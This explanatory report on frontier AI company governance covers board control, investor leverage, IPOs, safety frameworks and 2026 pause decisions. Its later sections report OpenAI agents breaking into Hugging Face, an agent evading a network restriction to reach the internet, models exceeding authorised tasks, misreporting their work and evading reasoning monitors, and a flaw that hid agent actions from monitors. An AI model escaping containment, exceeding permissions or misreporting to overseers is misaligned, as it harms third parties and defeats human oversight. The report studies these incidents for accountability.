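Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX have simpler arrangements. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chairman, has about 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He can elect every director alone. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, similar shares give the co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin about 52% of the votes between them, although neither is chief executive.

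Google DeepMind, which builds Alphabet's frontier models, is a subsidiary, so Alphabet decides how much authority DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, has over releases. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. Before the merger, he held about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes. SpaceX has since listed on the stock market, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts Musk's concentrated power there with Anthropic's group of seven. xAI was also a public benefit corporation until it dropped that status in 2024.

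| Company | Who elects the directors | Largest block of votes | Who can replace the chief executive | Who can stop a release, on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation's board | The foundation, with the only vote on appointments | The company's board, which the foundation can change | The Safety and Security Committee; the company's board and chief executive |
| Anthropic, once listed | The Trust elects most, shareholders the rest | Seven founders, 50.1% (about 61% with their own shares) | The board, most of which the Trust can change | The chief executive and a designated officer; the board |
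| Meta | Shareholders | Zuckerberg, about 61% | The board, which Zuckerberg can change | Company leaders; the board |
| Alphabet | Shareholders | Page and Brin, about 52% together | The board, which Page and Brin can change | Management, through governance bodies it does not name; the board |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Shareholders | Musk, about 79% before the merger and listing | The board, which Musk can change | Management, under vague rules; the board |

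Zuckerberg controls 61% of the votes at Meta, and Anthropic's seven founders together control almost the same share at their company. Zuckerberg can elect Meta's whole board, but the founders can elect only a minority of Anthropic's unless they find a way to change the Trust's powers.

Few of the rights in the last column have a public record of use. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is a claim, not a fact. That may be too strict, since an unused power can still deter. But outsiders can't distinguish a committee that deters risky releases from one that approves everything, even by reading its charter. The power to fire a chief executive has had at least one very public test.

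### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members at the time: Altman; the company's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired it; its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A majority could remove the chief executive without giving a reason. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no board seat or vote.

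- On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman over a video call and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board, and named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive. Microsoft found out minutes before the public did. Brockman quit that evening.
- On Saturday a senior executive told staff that the board had not acted because of malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Investors began pressing for Altman's return.
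- On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Around midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research group.
- On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Sutskever signed as well, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.
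- Late on Tuesday the company announced a deal. Altman would return as chief executive under a new board consisting of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

The board's legal power to fire Altman was effective. He lost his job within minutes, and nobody sued to reinstate him. WilmerHale, the law firm the new board hired to review the episode, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

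The board lost because the staff, OpenAI's most valuable asset, could quit, and Microsoft could give them jobs, computing power and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to quit more believable, since hundreds of people would otherwise have been threatening to make themselves unemployed. The staff's willingness to leave in turn made Microsoft's threat more believable, since it would otherwise have hired only two executives. The counterfactual test therefore has to treat the staff and Microsoft together. The employees also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, was in doubt.

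The episode does not settle whether a board can restrain the head of an AI company, although people often take it as proof that one cannot. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the two explanations may overlap. The directors gave almost no public explanation and had not prepared the staff or Microsoft. A board that could point to a specific danger in a particular model might have kept more support. It would also be asking employees to accept less, since those who would quit over the firing of a chief executive might accept a three-week delay to a model.

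Altman did not get everything he wanted. He and Brockman lost their board seats, and Altman regained his only in March 2024, after the review. D'Angelo, who had voted to fire him, stayed on the board.

The episode best supports the narrower claim that formal authority over a chief executive has little effect if the staff and the main supplier of computing power both side with the chief executive. OpenAI's 2025 undertakings do not address this problem. Anthropic's new structure, if thezvi has read it correctly, formalizes employees' influence through its share classes.

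### Musk's lawsuit and the right to sue

Someone would need the right to sue OpenAI's directors if they neglected its mission. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, claimed that right. He sued in February 2024, dropped the case, and filed again in federal court that August, alleging that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a means of enriching themselves. He asked the court to remove both men and undo the restructuring. He also sought a payment to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, which *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) put at more than $130 billion and other outlets put at $150 billion.

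On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the jury deliberated for about 90 minutes and found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Counted back from the federal filing, the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. Musk testified that he only grasped the extent of the change in 2023, but the jury found that he had known about the conduct as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

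Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal that IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes as already before that court is a separate one by xAI, which accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

Because the case was decided on dates, it did not settle whether OpenAI broke its charitable mission by building a business, or whether a donor can enforce such a mission at all. Witnesses testified on the first question, including two law professors who saw no problem with the for-profit arm, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports, but nobody ruled on it. On the second, charity law usually leaves enforcement to attorneys general, because the people a charity is supposed to help are too numerous or too hard to identify. In OpenAI's case they are the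 whole human race, and under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents them.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have the clearest right to hold OpenAI to its mission. Both are elected, so they answer to the voters of their own states, and Delaware has only about a million inhabitants. Both accepted OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, although California expressly reserved its rights.

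No official has the same role at Anthropic, because it is a public benefit corporation and not a charity. Delaware law lets shareholders of such a corporation sue if directors fail to balance its purposes, but only shareholders who own at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Members of the public who fear harm from Anthropic's models can't sue on that ground.

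### What the safety frameworks assign

Charters determine who can overrule a chief executive. The closest equivalent for everyday decisions about models is a company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), giving more credit for a promise that the company "will" do something than for a statement that it "may". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others checked the scores.

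Scores were low, with Anthropic first at 34%, OpenAI second at 33%, and a median of 18%. Risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks them, made up a quarter of the total. The table shows the risk governance score and three of its criteria for Microsoft and the five companies compared above.

| Company | Governance overall | Names who owns each risk | Has go/no-go rules | Has board-level risk oversight |
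|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 25% or less | 75% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 75% | 75% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 25% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 25% or less | 75% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 25% or less | 50% or more | 10% or less |

Most companies have written down how to decide whether a model may proceed, but far fewer have named a person responsible for the risk or given the board a defined role in the decision. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Even OpenAI, which scored 90% for an internal advisory group that reviews dangerous capabilities, allows its leadership to decide without the group. OpenAI and Anthropic also had clauses that let them consider competitors' practices when judging whether their own safeguards were adequate.

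Stelling and colleagues read only the companies' frameworks, so a low score does not prove that a company is careless. Anthropic scored 25% for board oversight on a framework that mentioned no risk committee. Its board now has one, and the company has rewritten its framework since the assessment. G42, an Emirati company, had the second-highest governance score, at 38%. The paper discloses that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped G42 write its framework.

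A high score doesn't guarantee good practice either, because the study gives companies credit for having a process, regardless of its quality, and can't verify that they follow it. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish these results.

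## What investors can demand through funding, votes and listings

Developers need investors' money to train frontier models, so investors may have influence even where a company's charter gives them no authority. They can attach conditions to their funding and vote their shares. Once a company is listed, they can also sell their shares, which lowers the price at which the company can issue new ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the investors behind the AI companies are betting on speed and "will not let the companies slow down".

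### Conditions on funding

The Japanese investment group SoftBank set the best-known condition when it agreed in March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The total would drop to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure its business by the end of the year. OpenAI finished the restructuring that October, and SoftBank paid.

SoftBank accepted a version of OpenAI's restructuring that left the nonprofit in control, so it probably cared more about its claim on profits than about who appointed the directors. Its deadline may have affected how quickly OpenAI carried out a plan it already had, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware seem to have had more influence than SoftBank over who would oversee the company afterwards.

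Anthropic gave its biggest corporate backers few formal rights. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the price of Anthropic's November 2026 share offering, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Both get non-voting Class N shares, thezvi notes. Legal filings made public in 2025 showed that Google had no board seat and could own at most 15% of the company.

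Google and Amazon's leverage over Anthropic comes from what they sell. They are its shareholders, suppliers and resellers, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* points out. Anthropic warned investors that cloud providers with their own AI models could favour those models on price or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Some of Amazon's money also depends on milestones. *Anthropic's S-1*, from the investment platform Augment, puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, including these instalments. A milestone based on sales would make a pause more expensive, though one based on building data centres might not.

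### How fixed contracts make a pause expensive

The Information estimated Anthropic's computing deals at $517 billion. Several other totals have since come from the company's filings, and they differ mainly because they count different contracts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) separates cloud services from leased chips.

| What the figure counts | Amount | Reported by |
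|---|---|---|
| Chip and server rental that Anthropic must pay for regardless of business conditions | At least $417 billion | Yeni Şafak |
| Cloud computing purchases | At least $475 billion | Kahn |
| Cloud purchases and chip leases | Up to $750 billion | Kahn |
| All purchases and leases, in the November filing | About $895 billion | The Tech Portal |

The type of contract matters. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a month on computing for training and is considering stopping all training for three months. It expects the delay to its next model to cost it $1 billion a month in sales.

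| Over the three months | It pays only for what it uses | It has a fixed contract |
|---|---|---|
| Computing costs saved | $9 billion | $0 |
| Sales lost | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Effect on cash | $6 billion more | $3 billion less |

The pause loses the same sales in both columns. Under the fixed contract, though, the company no longer saves anything to set against them.

Anthropic has a contract of this kind with a direct competitor, Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which it expects in December 2026. Three months of that capacity would cost about $9.3 billion even if Anthropic trained nothing on it. Anthropic could instead use the chips to serve customers or to do more safety research, which took about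 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July.

A pause of a few months would hurt Anthropic but would not bankrupt it. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within twelve months. Even if every customer stopped paying, it could meet those commitments and have $62 billion left for salaries and other expenses. The November offering and a private share sale added about $105 billion.

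A long pause is different because Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing. After the first year, about $826 billion of its commitments remain, far more than it has in the bank. Kahn reports only about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come as of June, and many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. If growth slowed, Anthropic could default on some of its financing, which would give its lenders legal remedies that ordinary shareholders don't have.

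More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. After a six-month freeze on releases, it would have no models that young. How much revenue it lost would depend largely on whether its rivals also froze, because customers would have more reason to switch if rivals kept launching. This fits thezvi's reading of the prospectus, which is that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow its general progress only if the whole industry does.

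### Shareholder votes

Shareholders in a listed American company can ask it to report on a danger or make a board committee responsible for it. Most such proposals are advisory, so directors may ignore them even if they pass. A founder with special voting shares can also defeat a proposal.

In late 2023 and 2024, the investment firm Arjuna Capital submitted nearly the same proposal to three companies, asking each to report on the risk of misinformation from generative AI. The last column gives an estimate of how other shareholders voted, based on the founders' voting shares given earlier and assuming that the founders opposed the proposal and everyone voted.

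| Company | Support among all votes | Votes held by controlling founders | Support among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 21% | None | About 21% |
| Alphabet | About 18% | 52% | About 38% |
| Meta | About 17% | 61% | About 44% |

Of the three companies, Meta had the lowest support for Arjuna's proposal on the official count, but the highest once Zuckerberg's votes are excluded. Founder control therefore made investors look much less worried than they were. It didn't decide the result, though, because the proposal fell short of a majority among the other shareholders at all three companies. The proposal asked for a report on misinformation, so the votes are little evidence of whether shareholders would back delaying a dangerous model.

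Anthropic's public shareholders will be in much the same position as Meta's. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that they will have "zero voice" in how the company is run. They can still vote, and the larger ones can sue, but they can't outvote the founders.

Founder control also protects a company that wants to be careful. If Anthropic stopped training for six months and its share price collapsed, a hedge fund could not vote in directors who would resume training. Founders can use their shares to defeat demands for more speed as well as requests for more caution, so investors' power to change these companies by voting depends mostly on what the founders already want.

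### What a stock listing changes

SpaceX, which includes Musk's AI business, listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion in its base offering. Anthropic listed on 19 November. The company and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. A private sale to companies including Nvidia and Microsoft brought the total to more than $107 billion. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

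Public shareholders who can't outvote the founders can still push down the share price by selling. Anthropic would have to issue about 600 million shares to raise another $50 billion at $83 a share, but at $50 it would need to issue a billion, leaving existing owners with a smaller part of the company. A lower price also makes employees' stock worth less, and OpenAI's staff had a share sale at stake when they threatened to leave in November 2023. A board planning an unpopular pause would therefore have reason to watch the share price even if no outside shareholder could remove the board.

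A company going public must warn investors about what could go wrong, and Anthropic warned that both taking safety precautions and missing dangers could hurt it financially. It acknowledged that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that do not take them. It also warned that it might discover dangerous abilities only after releasing a model and have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports. The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). An investor who cares only about money could therefore want more testing.

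These warnings took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of a draft that circulated in September. SpaceX used about 38 of 277, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The comparison is a poor measure of how seriously either company takes AI safety, because SpaceX also has rockets and satellites to describe, and because warnings protect a company from later claims that it misled investors. They might also help Anthropic if it ever pauses, since shareholders would find it harder to claim they weren't told that safety could slow it down. The draft called safety work "resource-intensive" but didn't state how much Anthropic spends on it.

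The prospectus also gave investors a reason to expect rapid AI development. In thezvi's interpretation, Anthropic's core plan is to have its models do more of the work of building their successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic conceded this approach could produce new models too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

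OpenAI is still private. It filed a confidential prospectus in June but said that some of the things it wanted to do were probably easier as a private company. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, telling Fortune that this was an "ill-advised moment" and that OpenAI had work to do on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

Safety may not be the main reason for the timing of OpenAI's listing, even if Altman's concern about it is sincere. A month earlier, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff that the company would be public in 2027, though she left open an earlier date, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). She added that the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March gave it flexibility. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI also wanted to see how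 the market received Anthropic.

### Does capital forbid slowing down?

Anthropic's public offering suggests that investors will fund a company that talks about slowing down. Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, and the company had lost federal business after refusing to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had said that its status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to discount the stock. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, and that the shares were priced at $83, above the advertised range of $70 to $78.

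This is good evidence against the strong claim that investors will not tolerate a cautious company, but weaker evidence that they would tolerate a long pause. They were buying a company whose revenue had just grown by about 45% in a quarter, and many may have assumed that it would never stop for long. Amodei challenged that assumption slightly on the day of the listing. In a message quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The shares still finished the day 17% above the offer price.

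In September, OpenAI held back a new model after poor results in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI had raised $122 billion six months earlier, so the case shows that a company with plenty of cash can afford to delay a model. It doesn't show that investors would have funded the delay.

Anthropic's valuation fell before its listing, from the $2 trillion investors had discussed in August to about $1.5 trillion by late October. The calls for a slower pace came during this period, but nobody can separate any effect they had from that of other changes. Anthropic's quarterly growth had slowed from 145% to 45%, it had cut the price of its Opus models by 20%, and technology shares were falling.

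Some critics think a slowdown could suit investors, because cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up with the American ones. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds the timing of the companies' calls for pacing "very suspicious", although she accepts that they have real safety concerns. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns of a "safety cartel". However, a slowdown that covered only American companies would help their Chinese competitors catch up. The commercial argument is therefore stronger if governments also restrict Chinese models or China's access to chips, and OpenAI reportedly supports a bill in Congress to tighten the limits on chips.

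Rosenbacke and colleagues are therefore right that existing contracts push companies towards speed, but "will not let" is too strong. Anthropic has the money for a short pause and founders whom shareholders can't outvote. A long pause while rivals kept going would be much harder to finance, and no frontier company has tried one. If Anthropic tries one, outsiders can compare its share price with the rest of the market on the day it announces the pause. They can't do that for OpenAI, whose shares don't trade publicly and whose prospectus remains confidential.

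## How companies decided to release, restrict or pause models

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, first for two weeks and then for eleven days. It also cancelled a planned release. Anthropic withheld one of its models from the general public. The table compares these decisions with two in which companies went ahead with training or release.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who decided | Trigger | Outsider who could have blocked it | What followed |
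|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its unconditional promise to pause | Its leaders and board | Competition, by its own account | None known | It could keep training without a clear lead |
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Anthropic | The model's skill at exploiting software flaws | None known | OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber abilities in September |
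| Announced 18 August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds its largest run | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in; early results for Astra | None known | The large run restarted on 28 August |
| 1 September | OpenAI approves Astra for release, with limits | OpenAI | Its own tests of the new safeguards | Its foundation's safety committee | Astra came out that month |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | OpenAI | An agent reached the internet during training | None known | Training resumed on 1 October |
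| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Poor results in internal safety tests | None known | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

"None known" does not mean that governments were powerless, only that no outsider had an established right to say no to that decision.

### Anthropic drops a promise and restricts a model

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, replaced that promise with one that depends on Anthropic having a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

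If Anthropic changed its rules because of competition, its rivals caused the change without contacting anyone. But a company that simply wanted to keep training could also have cited competition. The rewrite is better evidence of how little the promise had bound Anthropic. Under the previous version, the chief executive and a designated officer proposed changes and the board approved them after consulting the trustees, so the promise lasted only as long as the board wanted it to.

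Six weeks later, Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Restricting a model in this way disrupts a developer's business less than a pause, since training continues and some customers can still use the model. It also let Anthropic decide which organisations could protect their systems first.

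### How the Hugging Face break-in came to light

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains why the warning signs in May did not prevent the break-in. An internal team had noticed the agents' message board and internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Their staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected software, and the tests restarted.

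Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials. Its investigators connected the two events on 20 July, and OpenAI admitted its involvement the next day.

The people with authority to keep the tests switched off in early July therefore lacked information that others in the company had. OpenAI may not have needed Hugging Face's disclosure to discover the agents, because the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems. The disclosure probably had more effect on OpenAI's public admission, since it had already made the attack public.

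An earlier choice about monitoring may have mattered more than either. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation.

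The break-in also led OpenAI to change who can stop a run. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new procedure for the most serious alerts. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Staff on call can act without first persuading an executive. OpenAI says it has also clarified who can approve a restart, but its public summary doesn't name that person.

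The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that OpenAI's nonprofit must answer for how the company handled the incident. The attorneys general had secured commitments about these kinds of decisions, including how to supervise an untested model and when to resume testing. The foundation's safety committee has the power to halt a release, but OpenAI's posts of 18 August, 26 August and 1 September do not mention the committee, which may have acted in private.

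### Two pauses and a cancelled model

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, for models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety.

OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the break-in and because its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. According to Forlini, OpenAI had committed in the framework to pausing development at that level.

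OpenAI's conclusion that Astra might be Critical probably did not prompt the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates that conclusion to the night of 6 August. If the pause was over when OpenAI announced it on 18 August, it must have started by 4 August, before the formal finding, although worrying early results could have contributed. The break-in is the better explanation. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in a later statement it presented the pause as its response to the incident.

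The framework had a clearer effect on Astra's release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms the Critical rating and says that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI then judged those safeguards sufficient and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. By then it was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the company was revising its rules while applying them and judging its own compliance.

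OpenAI based its case for releasing Astra on tests modelled on the break-in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure 56% of the time when it ran without safeguards, while Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, later found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in its own simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results could be correct because the tests differed, but someone who had read only OpenAI's account would have formed too favourable a picture of Astra.

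The second pause began on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to be offline during training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the run continued for about two and a half more hours. The August procedure gave responders 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Unless OpenAI put this alert in a lower category, its staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

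Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found new ways onto the internet, and the company closed them. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that, in a separate review earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

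During the second pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer holding back a model on safety grounds. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done. Jain also said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In this case, OpenAI wanted Astra to persist with difficult work without exceeding its permissions.

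OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is the strongest evidence that a company can restrain itself, because OpenAI acted on test results before the model had caused any known harm to the public. But the sacrifice was limited, since OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and customers would have disliked a model that misreported its own work. It is unclear from Jain's explanation whether the safety team could have stopped the release if Altman had wanted to go ahead.

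OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later and two days before Anthropic's listing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the two companies as competing intensely for business customers. According to OpenAI's safety document, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. GPT-6.1 had failed partly on how it reported to users, so these results raise the question of what had improved. Jain told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not identify them. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether GPT-6.2 met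 the same standard or a lower one.

### Employees, Amodei's essay and Altman's pledge

Employees had been pressing for a slower pace since the break-in. Forlini reports that prominent safety experts signed the employees' public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for countries to coordinate the pace of development. When OpenAI announced its August pause, it used the letter's language, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate "this sort of pacing" between companies and countries. That shows agreement more than influence, since Pachocki may have held this view before the letter.

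In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned because he thought building superintelligent systems posed a risk to humanity. Amodei then published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for a global slowdown. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says the essay followed warnings from researchers who had left Anthropic. This order of events is consistent with employees having influenced Amodei, but he had been asking for regulation for years, and the Hugging Face break-in gave him another reason to write.

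Amodei also promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the access of an employee. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI on 12 September, the day the essay appeared. The evidence of influence is much stronger here because Altman was responding to a specific offer and matched its terms. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* omits this kind of pressure between rivals.

OpenAI's staff soon had reason to be careful about helping those evaluators. In October the company fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Having already lost their jobs, the three researchers had far less leverage than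 OpenAI's staff had in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave together.

### What the embedded evaluators can do

Embedded evaluators had agreements with both companies by late November 2026.

| Evaluator | Company | Task or access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's | Anthropic pays for the work and has other business with Accenture |
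| METR | Anthropic | Employee-level access for six researchers | A very small team for a company of this size |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Check whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
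| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the reported terms lets an evaluator halt a training run or block a release. Evaluators' influence depends on what they can find and publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports.

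Companies reasonably worry that an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a competitor. But the details that make a model valuable can also show whether it is dangerous. The agreement between Apollo and OpenAI addresses part of this problem. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, so an employee's warning could stay private if no document supports it.

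thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to the company's Slack messages and can speak only to some of the staff. None of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Someone doing that job could have asked why the September run continued for hours after the alert. OpenAI says that the agreements fulfil the White House Accord, which asks for less than Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a second assessment in early 2027, which would include how test results affect release decisions.

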